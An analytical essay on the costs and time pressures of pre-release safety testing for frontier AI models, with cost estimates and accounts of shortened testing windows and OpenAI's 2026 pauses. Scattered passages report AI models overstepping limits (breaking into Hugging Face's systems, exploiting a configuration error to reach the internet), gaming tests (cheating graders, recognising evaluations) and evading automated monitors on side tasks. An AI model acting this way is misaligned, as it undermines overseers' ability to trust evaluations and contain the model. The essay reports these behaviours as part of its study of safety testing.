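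The main cost of human red-teaming is paying people with rare skills for their time. The specialists who examined Opus 4.6 included virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, but Anthropic does not give their hours or fees. These specialists judged how much that model could help an attacker, so a more capable successor needs a new examination.

According to the published hours for an uplift trial, twenty participants worked up to 20 hours each, or at most 400 hours in total. Assuming they earned $100 to $300 an hour, 400 hours would cost $40,000 to $120,000. Anthropic also needed people to design the task, recruit participants and grade the results. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the virus trial and its scoring rules. With this work included, a rough estimate for a full trial might be $100,000 to $500,000.

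A large developer can easily afford that, but finding the time is harder. The participants worked for only three days, but recruiting them and grading their work presumably took much longer. Anthropic could not wait for the final model, so it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the trials and the expert red-teaming. It then compared the snapshot's automated test scores with the finished model's to argue that their dangerous abilities were similar. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. Anthropic had turned to human trials partly because those tests had become so easy that they could no longer rule out the danger.

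The virus trial suggests that it would be risky for a developer to save money by recruiting only people who use the new model and comparing them with the control group from an earlier trial. Participants had two days when Anthropic tested Opus 4, four days for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. The group using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group using Opus 4.5, and Anthropic thinks the shorter time may be part of the reason. Without a new control group, it would be hard to tell whether the extra errors came from a weaker model or a shorter deadline.

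A developer could also run fewer trials. The creative biology trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If a company could reliably predict such results from automated tests, it could run human trials only for models that bring a real jump in ability. The cost of an uplift trial would then be fixed per jump rather than per model, although Anthropic paid for trials of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

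### Safety post-training

Every new set of weights needs safety post-training. The developer pays for computing power, example conversations and people to judge the model's answers. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 with feedback from people and AI systems. It hires crowd workers through outside companies to compare answers and attack its models. It can reuse many of the examples for later models but has to run the training again.

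The cost of this work is hard to measure, even in principle. The same stage of training makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and many examples do both, so an accountant could assign a tenth of the stage's cost to safety, or half. The time spent on safety is just as hard to measure, because developers alternate between training and testing.

### Outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. Some organisations run their own tests on an early version of a model. Individual experts try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys about how much it helped. Others review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the tests.

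OpenAI chose the last option for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It trained the model to be dangerous to find out how much harm a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its work. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the method. It was cheaper than a second experiment, but the assessors had to rely on data OpenAI gave them.

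OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models. Some decline, and the company does not publish the amounts. Taxpayers pay the salaries of government testers, so the developer's part is mainly to prepare secure access, answer questions and wait for the results.

Computing power is probably a small part of the cost of this kind of work. CAISI used tens of millions of tokens in its study of Opus 4.6's hacking skills. Even at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for the newer Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost less than $4,000. The study also covered hundreds of hacking challenges and had experts work alongside the model, and the experts' time must have cost much more.

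Spending more on an outside test does not always improve it, because testers also need enough access to the model. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how fast they can use it. They soon reach the limit and cannot finish a large test before the release. Developers could fix this cheaply by giving testers more capacity.

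### Secure test environments

Tests of a model's hacking or biology skills have to run in a controlled environment. Testers may use a helpful-only model, which will answer any harmful request, so the developer has to restrict access to it and protect it from theft. The model also needs realistic tools and targets, but it must not be able to reach real computers outside the test.

Even a mathematics test needs some of this work. Arnal and colleagues ran each attempt in an isolated environment without internet access and graded the answers on a clean copy of the task. They consider this strict grading essential because many leading models tend to cheat. A model that could alter the grader might pass without solving the task.

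Machine costs are fairly easy to estimate. Renting the processors for a run of MLE-Bench costs about $2,700, roughly half the run's total cost. The salaries of the engineers who build, guard and monitor the environment are harder to assign to a single model. They are mostly a shared cost, because the same environment is used for one model after another.

A test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and the developer then has to pay to rebuild it or add more monitoring. In 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing and without human direction. As with uplift trials, the cost of containment depends more on jumps in ability than on the number of releases.

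### Documentation

Someone also has to write the system card. Anthropic mostly kept the earlier card's descriptions of ability tests it had already run on Opus 4.5 and changed the results. The new findings, their interpretation and the internal reviews needed fresh work. Anthropic corrected and updated the card twice within days of publishing it.

The cost of documentation depends mainly on the number of tests and how hard the results are to interpret. A clear pass or fail takes a few lines to report. Anthropic had to explain its reasoning at length and write a separate report for the AI-research threshold, because the result was unclear.

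### A rough total for one model

Anthropic does not disclose the cost of its assessment of Opus 4.6, and OpenAI does not disclose the cost of its outside testing. Zhang and his co-authors found that developers also do not disclose how much of their development spending goes on a single version. Any total for safety work therefore rests on assumptions. The following estimate is for a model assessed about as thoroughly as Opus 4.6.

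| Part of the work | Low assumptions | Low cost | High assumptions | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running automated tests | 20 tests at $500 a run, 5 repeats, 3 snapshots | $0.15 million | 50 tests at $3,000 a run, 10 repeats, 5 snapshots | $7.5 million |
| Uplift trials and expert red-teaming | 2 trials at $100,000; 12 experts for 40 hours at $150 | $0.3 million | 2 trials at $500,000; 12 experts for 80 hours at $300 | $1.3 million |
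| Fees for outside testers | 4 organisations at $25,000 | $0.1 million | 4 organisations at $250,000 | $1 million |
| The developer's own staff | 30 people for one month at $40,000 each | $1.2 million | 150 people for two months at $80,000 each | $24 million |
| Total | | about $2 million | | about $34 million |

The $500 for a test run is the average cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The $3,000 is close to the cost of the most expensive single run of GAIA, a test of general assistants on the same leaderboard. The numbers of snapshots, staff and hours, the fees, and the salaries are guesses.

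Staff make up about 70 percent of the total in both the low and high cases, so the total depends far more on the number of people than on the price of any one benchmark. That could change if the cost of running the best models keeps multiplying every year. If the price of a test run rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the tests would cost $75 million in the high case, three times as much as the staff.

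The estimate leaves out safety post-training, which might cost more than everything in the table. It also leaves out building new tests and secure environments, which serve several models, and any sales the developer loses while waiting for results. For the items in the table, $10 million is a reasonable working figure, but the true cost could easily be a third of that or three times as much.

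## How shorter lifetimes change the cost share and the incentive to spend

Whether $10 million is a lot to spend on testing a model depends on what the model earns. Let S be the cost of the safety work on one model, R the revenue the model earns each month, and L its commercial lifetime in months. The model earns R × L over its lifetime, so the share that goes on safety work is

share = S / (R × L)

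If a model's lifetime L halves and nothing else changes, the share of its revenue spent on safety work doubles. If monthly revenue R then doubles, the share returns to its old level. For example, safety work that costs $12 million takes 1 percent of the revenue of a model that earns $100 million a month for a year. If the model sells for only six months, the same work takes 2 percent at that monthly revenue, or 1 percent if the model earns $200 million a month.

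A developer can also keep the share steady by reusing old work. Suppose lifetimes fall by a factor k while monthly revenue stays the same. Lifetime revenue falls to R × L / k, so the safety cost has to fall to S / k. The developer can then afford to do only 1/k of the work afresh, and the reuse share it needs is

1 − 1/k

The required reuse share is a half when lifetimes halve, two thirds when they fall to a third, and three quarters when they fall to a quarter. The formula sets the cost of reuse at zero. If checking that an old result still holds costs a tenth as much as producing a new one, the required share for a halved lifetime rises to 56 percent.

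If monthly revenue rises by a factor m, the fraction of safety work that the developer needs to reuse falls to 1 − m/k, and once m reaches k no extra reuse is needed. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, the time that Anthropic's flagship served fell from 111 days to 42. If revenue had stayed flat, Anthropic would have had to reuse 62 percent of its safety work to keep the cost share constant. But its daily revenue grew almost sixfold, so its safety cost per model could have doubled without raising the share.

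### GPT-5 as a worked example

Suppose OpenAI spent $60 million on safety work specific to GPT-5. This figure is an assumption, set well above the working figure for testing a model like Opus 4.6 to leave room for safety post-training. Sevilla and colleagues estimate $6 billion in revenue and $2 billion in gross profit for GPT-5's 127 days as flagship, so the safety work would have cost 1 percent of revenue and 3 percent of gross profit. If GPT-5 had lasted half as long at the same monthly revenue, those shares would have been 2 and 6 percent.

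Safety work's share of gross profit is less certain than its share of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's gross margin between 25 and 45 percent, which would make the $60 million spent on safety work between 2 and 4 percent of gross profit. OpenAI also reportedly passes about a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. That $1.2 billion payment leaves about $0.8 billion of gross profit, and the safety work takes 7.5 percent of it. Other running costs use up the rest, so OpenAI had to pay for the safety work largely with investors' money.

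Still, $60 million is less than four days of gross profit at GPT-5's average rate. A developer that loses a week of sales because of safety work could lose more gross profit than it spends on the work.

### What a delay costs

Suppose safety testing had delayed GPT-5 by two weeks and its successor had still come out on the same date. GPT-5 would have lost 14 of its 127 days as flagship, or 11 percent. At the average rate, OpenAI takes in up to $0.66 billion of revenue and $0.22 billion of gross profit in 14 days. That gross profit is more than three times the assumed cost of the safety work.

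These figures are an upper bound on the sales lost in those two weeks, because the older model keeps selling. Most ChatGPT subscribers would have gone on paying, and OpenAI would have lost only the extra revenue that GPT-5 brought in. If that extra revenue was a tenth of the total, the delay would have cost about $66 million in revenue and $22 million in gross profit, which is less than the safety work cost. The lost gross profit would have exceeded $60 million only if the extra revenue was more than about 27 percent of the total. The calculation doesn't count later sales lost from businesses that move to a rival during the two weeks, and they may stay there for months.

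Even so, delay may be a bigger concern than the money spent on safety work. A delay of D days takes up D/L of a model's lifetime of L days, and revenue growth doesn't reduce that fraction. If monthly revenue doubles, the cost share of safety work halves, but each day of delay costs twice as much. A two-week delay would have equaled a third of the 42 days that Opus 4.7 was the flagship. Anthropic took in $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so two weeks of revenue came to $2.6 billion, though the true loss from a delay would again be much smaller.

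### Taxes on performance, development and time

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the end of 2022. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Leike divided these taxes into those on performance, development and time to deployment.

A performance tax is a loss of ability from safety training. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power a safer model needs to match the original. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Leike thinks even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another model. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, for instance, saw wider adoption than OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter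 safeguards, though the products also differed in other ways. A developer or its customers pay this tax with every use, so a shorter lifetime doesn't raise it as a share of revenue.

The development tax corresponds to S and covers researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who judge a model's answers. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Five percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research in the four months before GPT-5 would be $250 million, or about 4 percent of GPT-5's revenue and 12.5 percent of its gross profit. That probably overestimates S. Leike says most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so it should not grow in proportion to the research budget, and much of the work on InstructGPT made the model more useful as well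 as safer.

The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one that behaves well enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of Leike's post, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Three months would still be about 70 percent of GPT-5's time as flagship. A developer that releases a model every few months would struggle to leave all this work until the end. Leike also warned that refining the existing process would stop helping once models did tasks that people struggle to judge, because developers would then need new methods.

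A safety method can be affordable but slow to develop. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. It rates this approach as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not very competitive on date, because it is probably harder to get right and so takes longer to develop.

### When a heavier burden changes behaviour

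A larger cost share does not by itself give a developer a reason to do less safety work. Suppose a rule requires $60 million of tests for every model. A developer considering another $1 million of red-teaming compares that $1 million with the benefit of the extra red-teaming. It has to pay the $60 million either way, so that cost shouldn't affect the decision, whether the model sells for two months or twelve.

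This reasoning fails if the developer cannot afford to do both, or if the cost leads it to skip a release or leave the market. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety or leaves it unchanged, but a standard that is too strict can make the business unprofitable and drive the AI company out of the market.

There is good evidence from other industries that a shortage of funds can harm safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. They also studied a tax holiday, the 2008 financial crisis and swings in the oil price,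 which suddenly changed how much cash some companies had. Injuries tended to fall when companies gained cash and rise when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard for managers to measure. Both seem true of AI safety work too.

The pattern among airlines is less simple. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones. But according to Brigham Young University, Madsen's later study of 133 airlines found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which profits missed or beat the airline's goal. Managers may take more risks when a small saving would let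 them reach a target, which is a different problem from a lack of money.

The largest AI developers can afford the testing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and $60 million is less than a twentieth of 1 percent of that. OpenAI relies more visibly on new investment. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as $13.07 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If investors stopped covering such losses, OpenAI would have to cut something, and safety work might be easy to cut. For now, a small developer is more likely to run short of money. A company with a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue would have taken in only $60 million during GPT-5's 127 days, so matching the assumed spending would use up all of that revenue.

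Research on mines gives a clearer test of whether money or time matters more for safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how American metal mines responded to changes in world metal prices. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but the mine also loses more revenue for each hour that workers spend on safety training instead of producing metal. A 1 percent rise in the price led to 0.15 percent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker, and government inspectors found 0.13 percent more violations of safety rules.

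Charles and colleagues then looked at companies that owned several mines producing different metals. When the price of one metal rose, the owner had more cash to spend at its other mines, but an hour of work at those mines was worth no more than before. The injury rate at those mines fell. So more cash improved safety, but when the price of a mine's own metal rose, the pressure to produce outweighed the extra cash.

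An AI developer with fast-growing sales is like a mine in a price boom. It has more money for tests, but each day of delay before a release costs it more. The comparison is imperfect because a mine chooses between training and digging every day, while a developer mostly faces such a choice before a release. Still, it is a reason to doubt that rising revenue alone will prevent cuts to testing.

### Effort that the developer chooses

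Developers also do safety work that no rule requires, and they can decide how much to do. A shorter model lifetime can reduce this voluntary work even at a company with plenty of cash.

Suppose the benefit to the developer of spending S on a model's safety is

a × L × ln(S)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a number for how much safety is worth to the developer per month of sales. With a logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so every extra dollar helps less than the one before. One more dollar brings in a × L / S. The developer should keep spending until that equals one dollar, which gives

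S = a × L

If the lifetime L halves, the best amount to spend on each model, a × L, halves too. Revenue, R × L, also halves, so the share of revenue spent stays at a/R.

In the GPT-5 example, L is about 4.2 months, so an S of $60 million means that a is about $14 million a month. At half the lifetime, the developer would spend $30 million on a model that brings in $3 billion, which is still 1 percent. Its yearly safety budget would also stay the same, because it would release twice as many models and spend half as much on each. An investor reading the accounts would therefore see no change in the cost share or the yearly budget, even though each model had received half as much safety work.

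This illustrative result depends on the choice of a logarithm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses a different curve for safety training by businesses that build on someone else's model. There, the best amount of training is proportional to the size of the market raised to the power 1/(1 + β), where β measures how quickly extra training data reduces accidents. The paper varies market size instead of lifetime, but halving the months of sales has the same effect as halving the market. If β is 1, halving the months cuts spending by 29 percent, from $60 million to about $42 million, and raises its share of revenue to 1.4 percent.

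The value of a may also grow with sales, since a company with more revenue has more to lose from a scandal. If a rises in proportion to R, spending is proportional to the model's lifetime revenue. Anthropic's revenue per flagship roughly doubled between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, so on this assumption the company would have had reason to spend about twice as much on each model despite the shorter lifetimes.

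The same method gives the best testing time. If the benefit of testing for T days is a × L × ln(T), and each day of delay costs the developer w, the best number of days is a × L / w. Halving the lifetime L therefore halves the best testing time. If rising sales also double w, the best testing time falls to a quarter of the original when a stays the same, and to half when a doubles too.

### Benefits that outlast a model

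The simple formula assumes that safety work stops paying off when the model stops selling, which is too pessimistic. A developer whose model causes serious harm may lose the trust of customers for later models as well, and injured people can sue after the model has gone off sale. A test method that works well on one model may also help with the next. If b is the value of such lasting benefits, the best amount to spend becomes

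S = a × L + b

If lasting benefits justify half of the $60 million, halving the model's lifetime reduces spending by only a quarter. The table compares the four cases, which all start from $60 million per model and 1 percent of revenue and assume constant monthly revenue.

| How the developer sets its spending | Spending after the lifetime halves | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixes the amount | $60 million | 2 percent |
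| Logarithmic benefit, tied to months of sales | $30 million | 1 percent |
| Curve from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, with β = 1 | $42 million | 1.4 percent |
| Logarithmic benefit, half of it lasting | $45 million | 1.5 percent |

The size of b for an AI company is hard to know. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. This suggests that a poor safety record can be expensive, although other differences between companies may explain part of the gap. Even so, the companies in their study cut back on safety when short of cash.

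Legal liability deters harm best when the developer can afford to pay for the damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay more than it and its insurers have. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases.

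Safety work can also bring in customers. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of a similar size, according to Leike. People even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike adds that this comparison left out content restrictions, which some customers dislike. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people will pay for a model that does what they ask, but weaker evidence that they will pay for one that refuses dangerous requests.

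Even when buyers want a safer model, the developer may spend too little on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explains this through bargaining. A safer model saves money for every business that uses it, but each business negotiates its own fee and keeps part of the saving. The businesses might gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they can't arrange this when each negotiates separately. The paper covers ordinary accidents, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophic risks, which customers probably have even less reason to pay to prevent.

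### Fewer releases, and shortages other than money

A developer that releases a model every six months instead of every three months halves its yearly bill for required safety work. *Product Cycle and the Industry Cycle* (2026), a theoretical paper on product lifetimes in general, treats product lifetime as a choice firms make. In the paper's model, firms that struggle to raise money keep their old products on the market during a recession and wait for the economy to improve before launching new ones.

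The paper also predicts that firms with easy access to finance will keep products on the market longer in a boom, because they don't want a new product to take sales from one that is doing well. That doesn't fit AI very well. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and demand was growing fast, yet it replaced its Opus models within months. Competition is the likely reason, since a developer that keeps its old model as flagship still loses customers to rivals.

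*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* simulates a race between three AI companies and finds that when one company alone adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way. Releasing fewer models would reduce one developer's safety costs, but the developer would also lose customers, and its rivals would not necessarily slow down to match.

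Scarce staff and computing power may limit safety work before money does. Safety tests need some of the same machines that run models for customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic cannot sell its models' output without enough computing capacity. If new data centres are late, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity elsewhere.

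*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a company that divides its chips between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so it can give more to one use only by taking from another. The paper assumes that the company starts with 50 percent of its chips on capability research, 5 percent on safety and the rest on customers. Quadrupling the safety share to 20 percent would take 15 percent of the company's chips away from customers or capability research. Because the paper assumes diminishing returns, the company would then learn about safety only 1.5 times as fast.

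When chips are scarce, a safety test uses chips that the company could have used for other work. A test that costs $50,000 at list prices may displace work worth more than that, and a large cash balance won't help if there are no spare machines to rent. The same is true of specialists whom a developer can't replace at short notice. These shortages could lead developers to rush testing regardless of how model lifetimes change.

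### Harm to people outside the market

Most of the benefits in these calculations go to the developer. Safety work also protects people who neither buy the developer's models nor own its shares, and the value of that protection does not necessarily shrink when a model earns for fewer months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread widely, appears late or is hard to trace.

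*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two sources of danger. Having a model of a given ability in use adds risk every month, while training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each gain in ability. The paper is about losing control of AI far more advanced than today's, but the distinction also helps show why months of revenue are a poor guide to the danger from ordinary releases. If a model sells for half as long but is just as large an advance on the one before, the danger from the advance doesn't fall. Each new model adds less of that danger only if faster releases bring smaller advances.

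The monthly danger may not halve either, because old models stay on sale and attackers can still use them. If a model helps someone design a weapon, the design still works after the developer withdraws the model.

Suppose safety work on each model is also worth c × ln(S) to outsiders, however long the model sells. Leaving aside the lasting benefits b, the best amount for everyone together is a × L + c, but the developer still chooses a × L. If c is $60 million, the developer in the GPT-5 example spends $60 million when $120 million would be best. After the lifetime halves, it spends $30 million when $90 million would be best, so its spending falls from half of the best amount to a third. The value of c is invented, but the fraction falls for any positive value.

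A developer can choose to consider harm to outsiders even when preventing it brings in no revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. The duty does not specify how much testing to do. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers what AI could cost the company's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on that harm, including who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

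## What has happened to testing time as releases sped up

A day of delay can cost a developer more than a day of testing does, so developers may well cut testing time before they cut testing budgets. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers do not routinely publish when testing of a model began and ended or how many people took part. The evidence comes from remarks in system cards, the dates on published documents and testers who spoke to reporters.

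### From six months to a few days

In the best-known report, from April 2025, the Financial Times found that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but only days to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the newspaper's findings. People involved in the work described less thorough tests and too few resources. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were close to the testing but spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check their account against OpenAI's records.

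One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Tests that last a few days could miss abilities like these.

OpenAI had also promised to test for misuse by giving models extra training on specialised data, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. This takes time, custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included a result for a specially trained GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing snapshots instead of finished models. OpenAI replied that the snapshots were nearly identical to the models it released.

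The company's main defence was that automated tests had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the change, since automated tests can put a model through thousands of questions in a day. It helps less with expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

The comparison with GPT-4 also makes the decline look steeper than it was. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, OpenAI had little practice in testing anything like it, and few rivals were close behind. By the time of o3, OpenAI had tested o1, a model of the same kind. The report gives good evidence that o3's testers had much less time than GPT-4's, but we can't tell from two models how fast testing time fell in between.

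### Days instead of weeks for outside testers

Fifteen months later, Axios heard similar complaints from people who test models for a living. Some said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not report how many testers said this or which developers and models they meant, so it is hard to know how common the problem was.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had one week for each set of tests on Opus 4.6, which fits their account. But without the same figure for earlier models, outsiders can't tell whether a week was less than usual.

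Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this explains the short test periods, the limited access and the expensive benchmarks. Testers with no right to three weeks get whatever time the release schedule leaves. Chan's explanation has little to do with how long models sell.

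A week of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, so testers have to work out how a model would behave if it didn't know about the test. Many models also score so high on the standard hacking tests that the tests no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. Cisco had to write its own benchmark for its new security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects that when every model scores 95 percent, developers may have trained their models on the benchmark.

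Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that the days before a public release are no longer the most important. A capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or during the developer's own tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during such tests. Hobbhahn and some other testers want outsiders to examine models during training instead. If developers agreed, the final test period might shrink while total testing time grew, so counting only the final days would be misleading.

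### Time pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that its staff were short of time and used the model to help debug the software that was testing it. They also left out three hacking puzzles, partly for lack of time. This is the most direct evidence of a shortage of testing time in 2026, because Anthropic was describing its own work and had little to gain from mentioning the problem.

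A model that helps to repair its own tests could alter the results. That seems unlikely here, because Anthropic's assessment found about as little misbehaviour overall in Opus 4.6 as in Opus 4.5. But this reasoning is partly circular if any of that assessment ran on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to fix. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being detected by automated monitors. A more capable successor would need closer supervision while repairing its tests, which would take up some of the time the developer hoped to save.

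Anthropic called the assessment of Opus 4.6 its most comprehensive so far, so it was running more tests than before rather than cutting tests to meet the deadline. But it hurried some of the work, so the time pressure affected how carefully staff could do each task, which is much harder for an outsider to measure than the number of tests.

### Late, thin and missing reports

A developer in a hurry can also release a model first and publish the safety results afterwards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. Experts told TechCrunch that the card left out key safety details. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and explained to TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model.

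The same month, the news report *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) noted accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards to release models faster and had failed to publish safety reports on time. Twelve former employees had just filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

A company may finish testing before a release and then take weeks to write up the results, so a late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor. But customers and outside researchers can't check the work until they have the report, and the shorter a model's lifetime, the more of it they spend waiting. If a model is a company's flagship for three months, a report published six weeks after release is missing for about half of that time.

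California and the European Union have since introduced safety and transparency rules for the most capable models, and OpenAI published a document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit them. Companies still publish some reports after releasing the model. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6 promptly in February 2026, but its separate report on sabotage risk followed a few days after the launch, a much shorter delay than for the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 reports.

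### Longer reports and harder tests

Anthropic's system cards have mostly become longer, though they got shorter after Fable 5. The card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, had 120 pages, and the one for Opus 4.6, nine months later, had nearly twice as many.

Some of the extra pages describe better tests. Anthropic wrote several new and more complex tests of Opus 4.6's safeguards because recent models scored near the maximum on the old ones. It also used interpretability methods more, which examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. One of the three teams that tested for dangerous abilities was one Anthropic had recently formed.

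Other pages are there because the model was harder to assess. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test and repeated some of their audits to see whether the model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. They would not have needed this experiment for a model that couldn't recognise tests. Anthropic also warned that confidently ruling out the most dangerous levels of ability "is becoming increasingly difficult", so a developer can test each new model more and still be less sure of the result.

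Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and these all come from one company. They weaken the idea that developers in general are simply cutting back on tests, but they are no evidence that OpenAI, Google or xAI expanded their testing at the same rate.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the suspended work case by case to decide what could safely restart.

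OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause applied to the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to gather evidence that it could proceed safely.

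One reason for the slowdown was OpenAI's new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded by 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, according to its *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took more than three weeks to determine whether Astra had reached this level, while o3's testers reportedly had days for all their tests.

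In late September, OpenAI postponed the release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay is good evidence that safety concerns could still hold up a commercial release.

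By then OpenAI had again paused training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models, this time from 20 September to 1 October. Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives these dates in its account of *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November description of its new procedures. Because the pause covered evaluation, it presumably delayed some safety tests.

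Under the new procedures, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can. OpenAI acknowledges that it now demands stronger evidence and that this slows its releases. It also wants to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete some structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

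OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and it reports "great cost and delays" to its research from its security work. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The cost of monitoring and security grows with the amount of training and testing a company does. OpenAI would pay it even for a model that never went on sale, so a shorter commercial lifetime would not make it a fixed cost per generation.

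OpenAI has also begun to let outside testers work inside the company, which could make them less dependent on the few days before each release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations in the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

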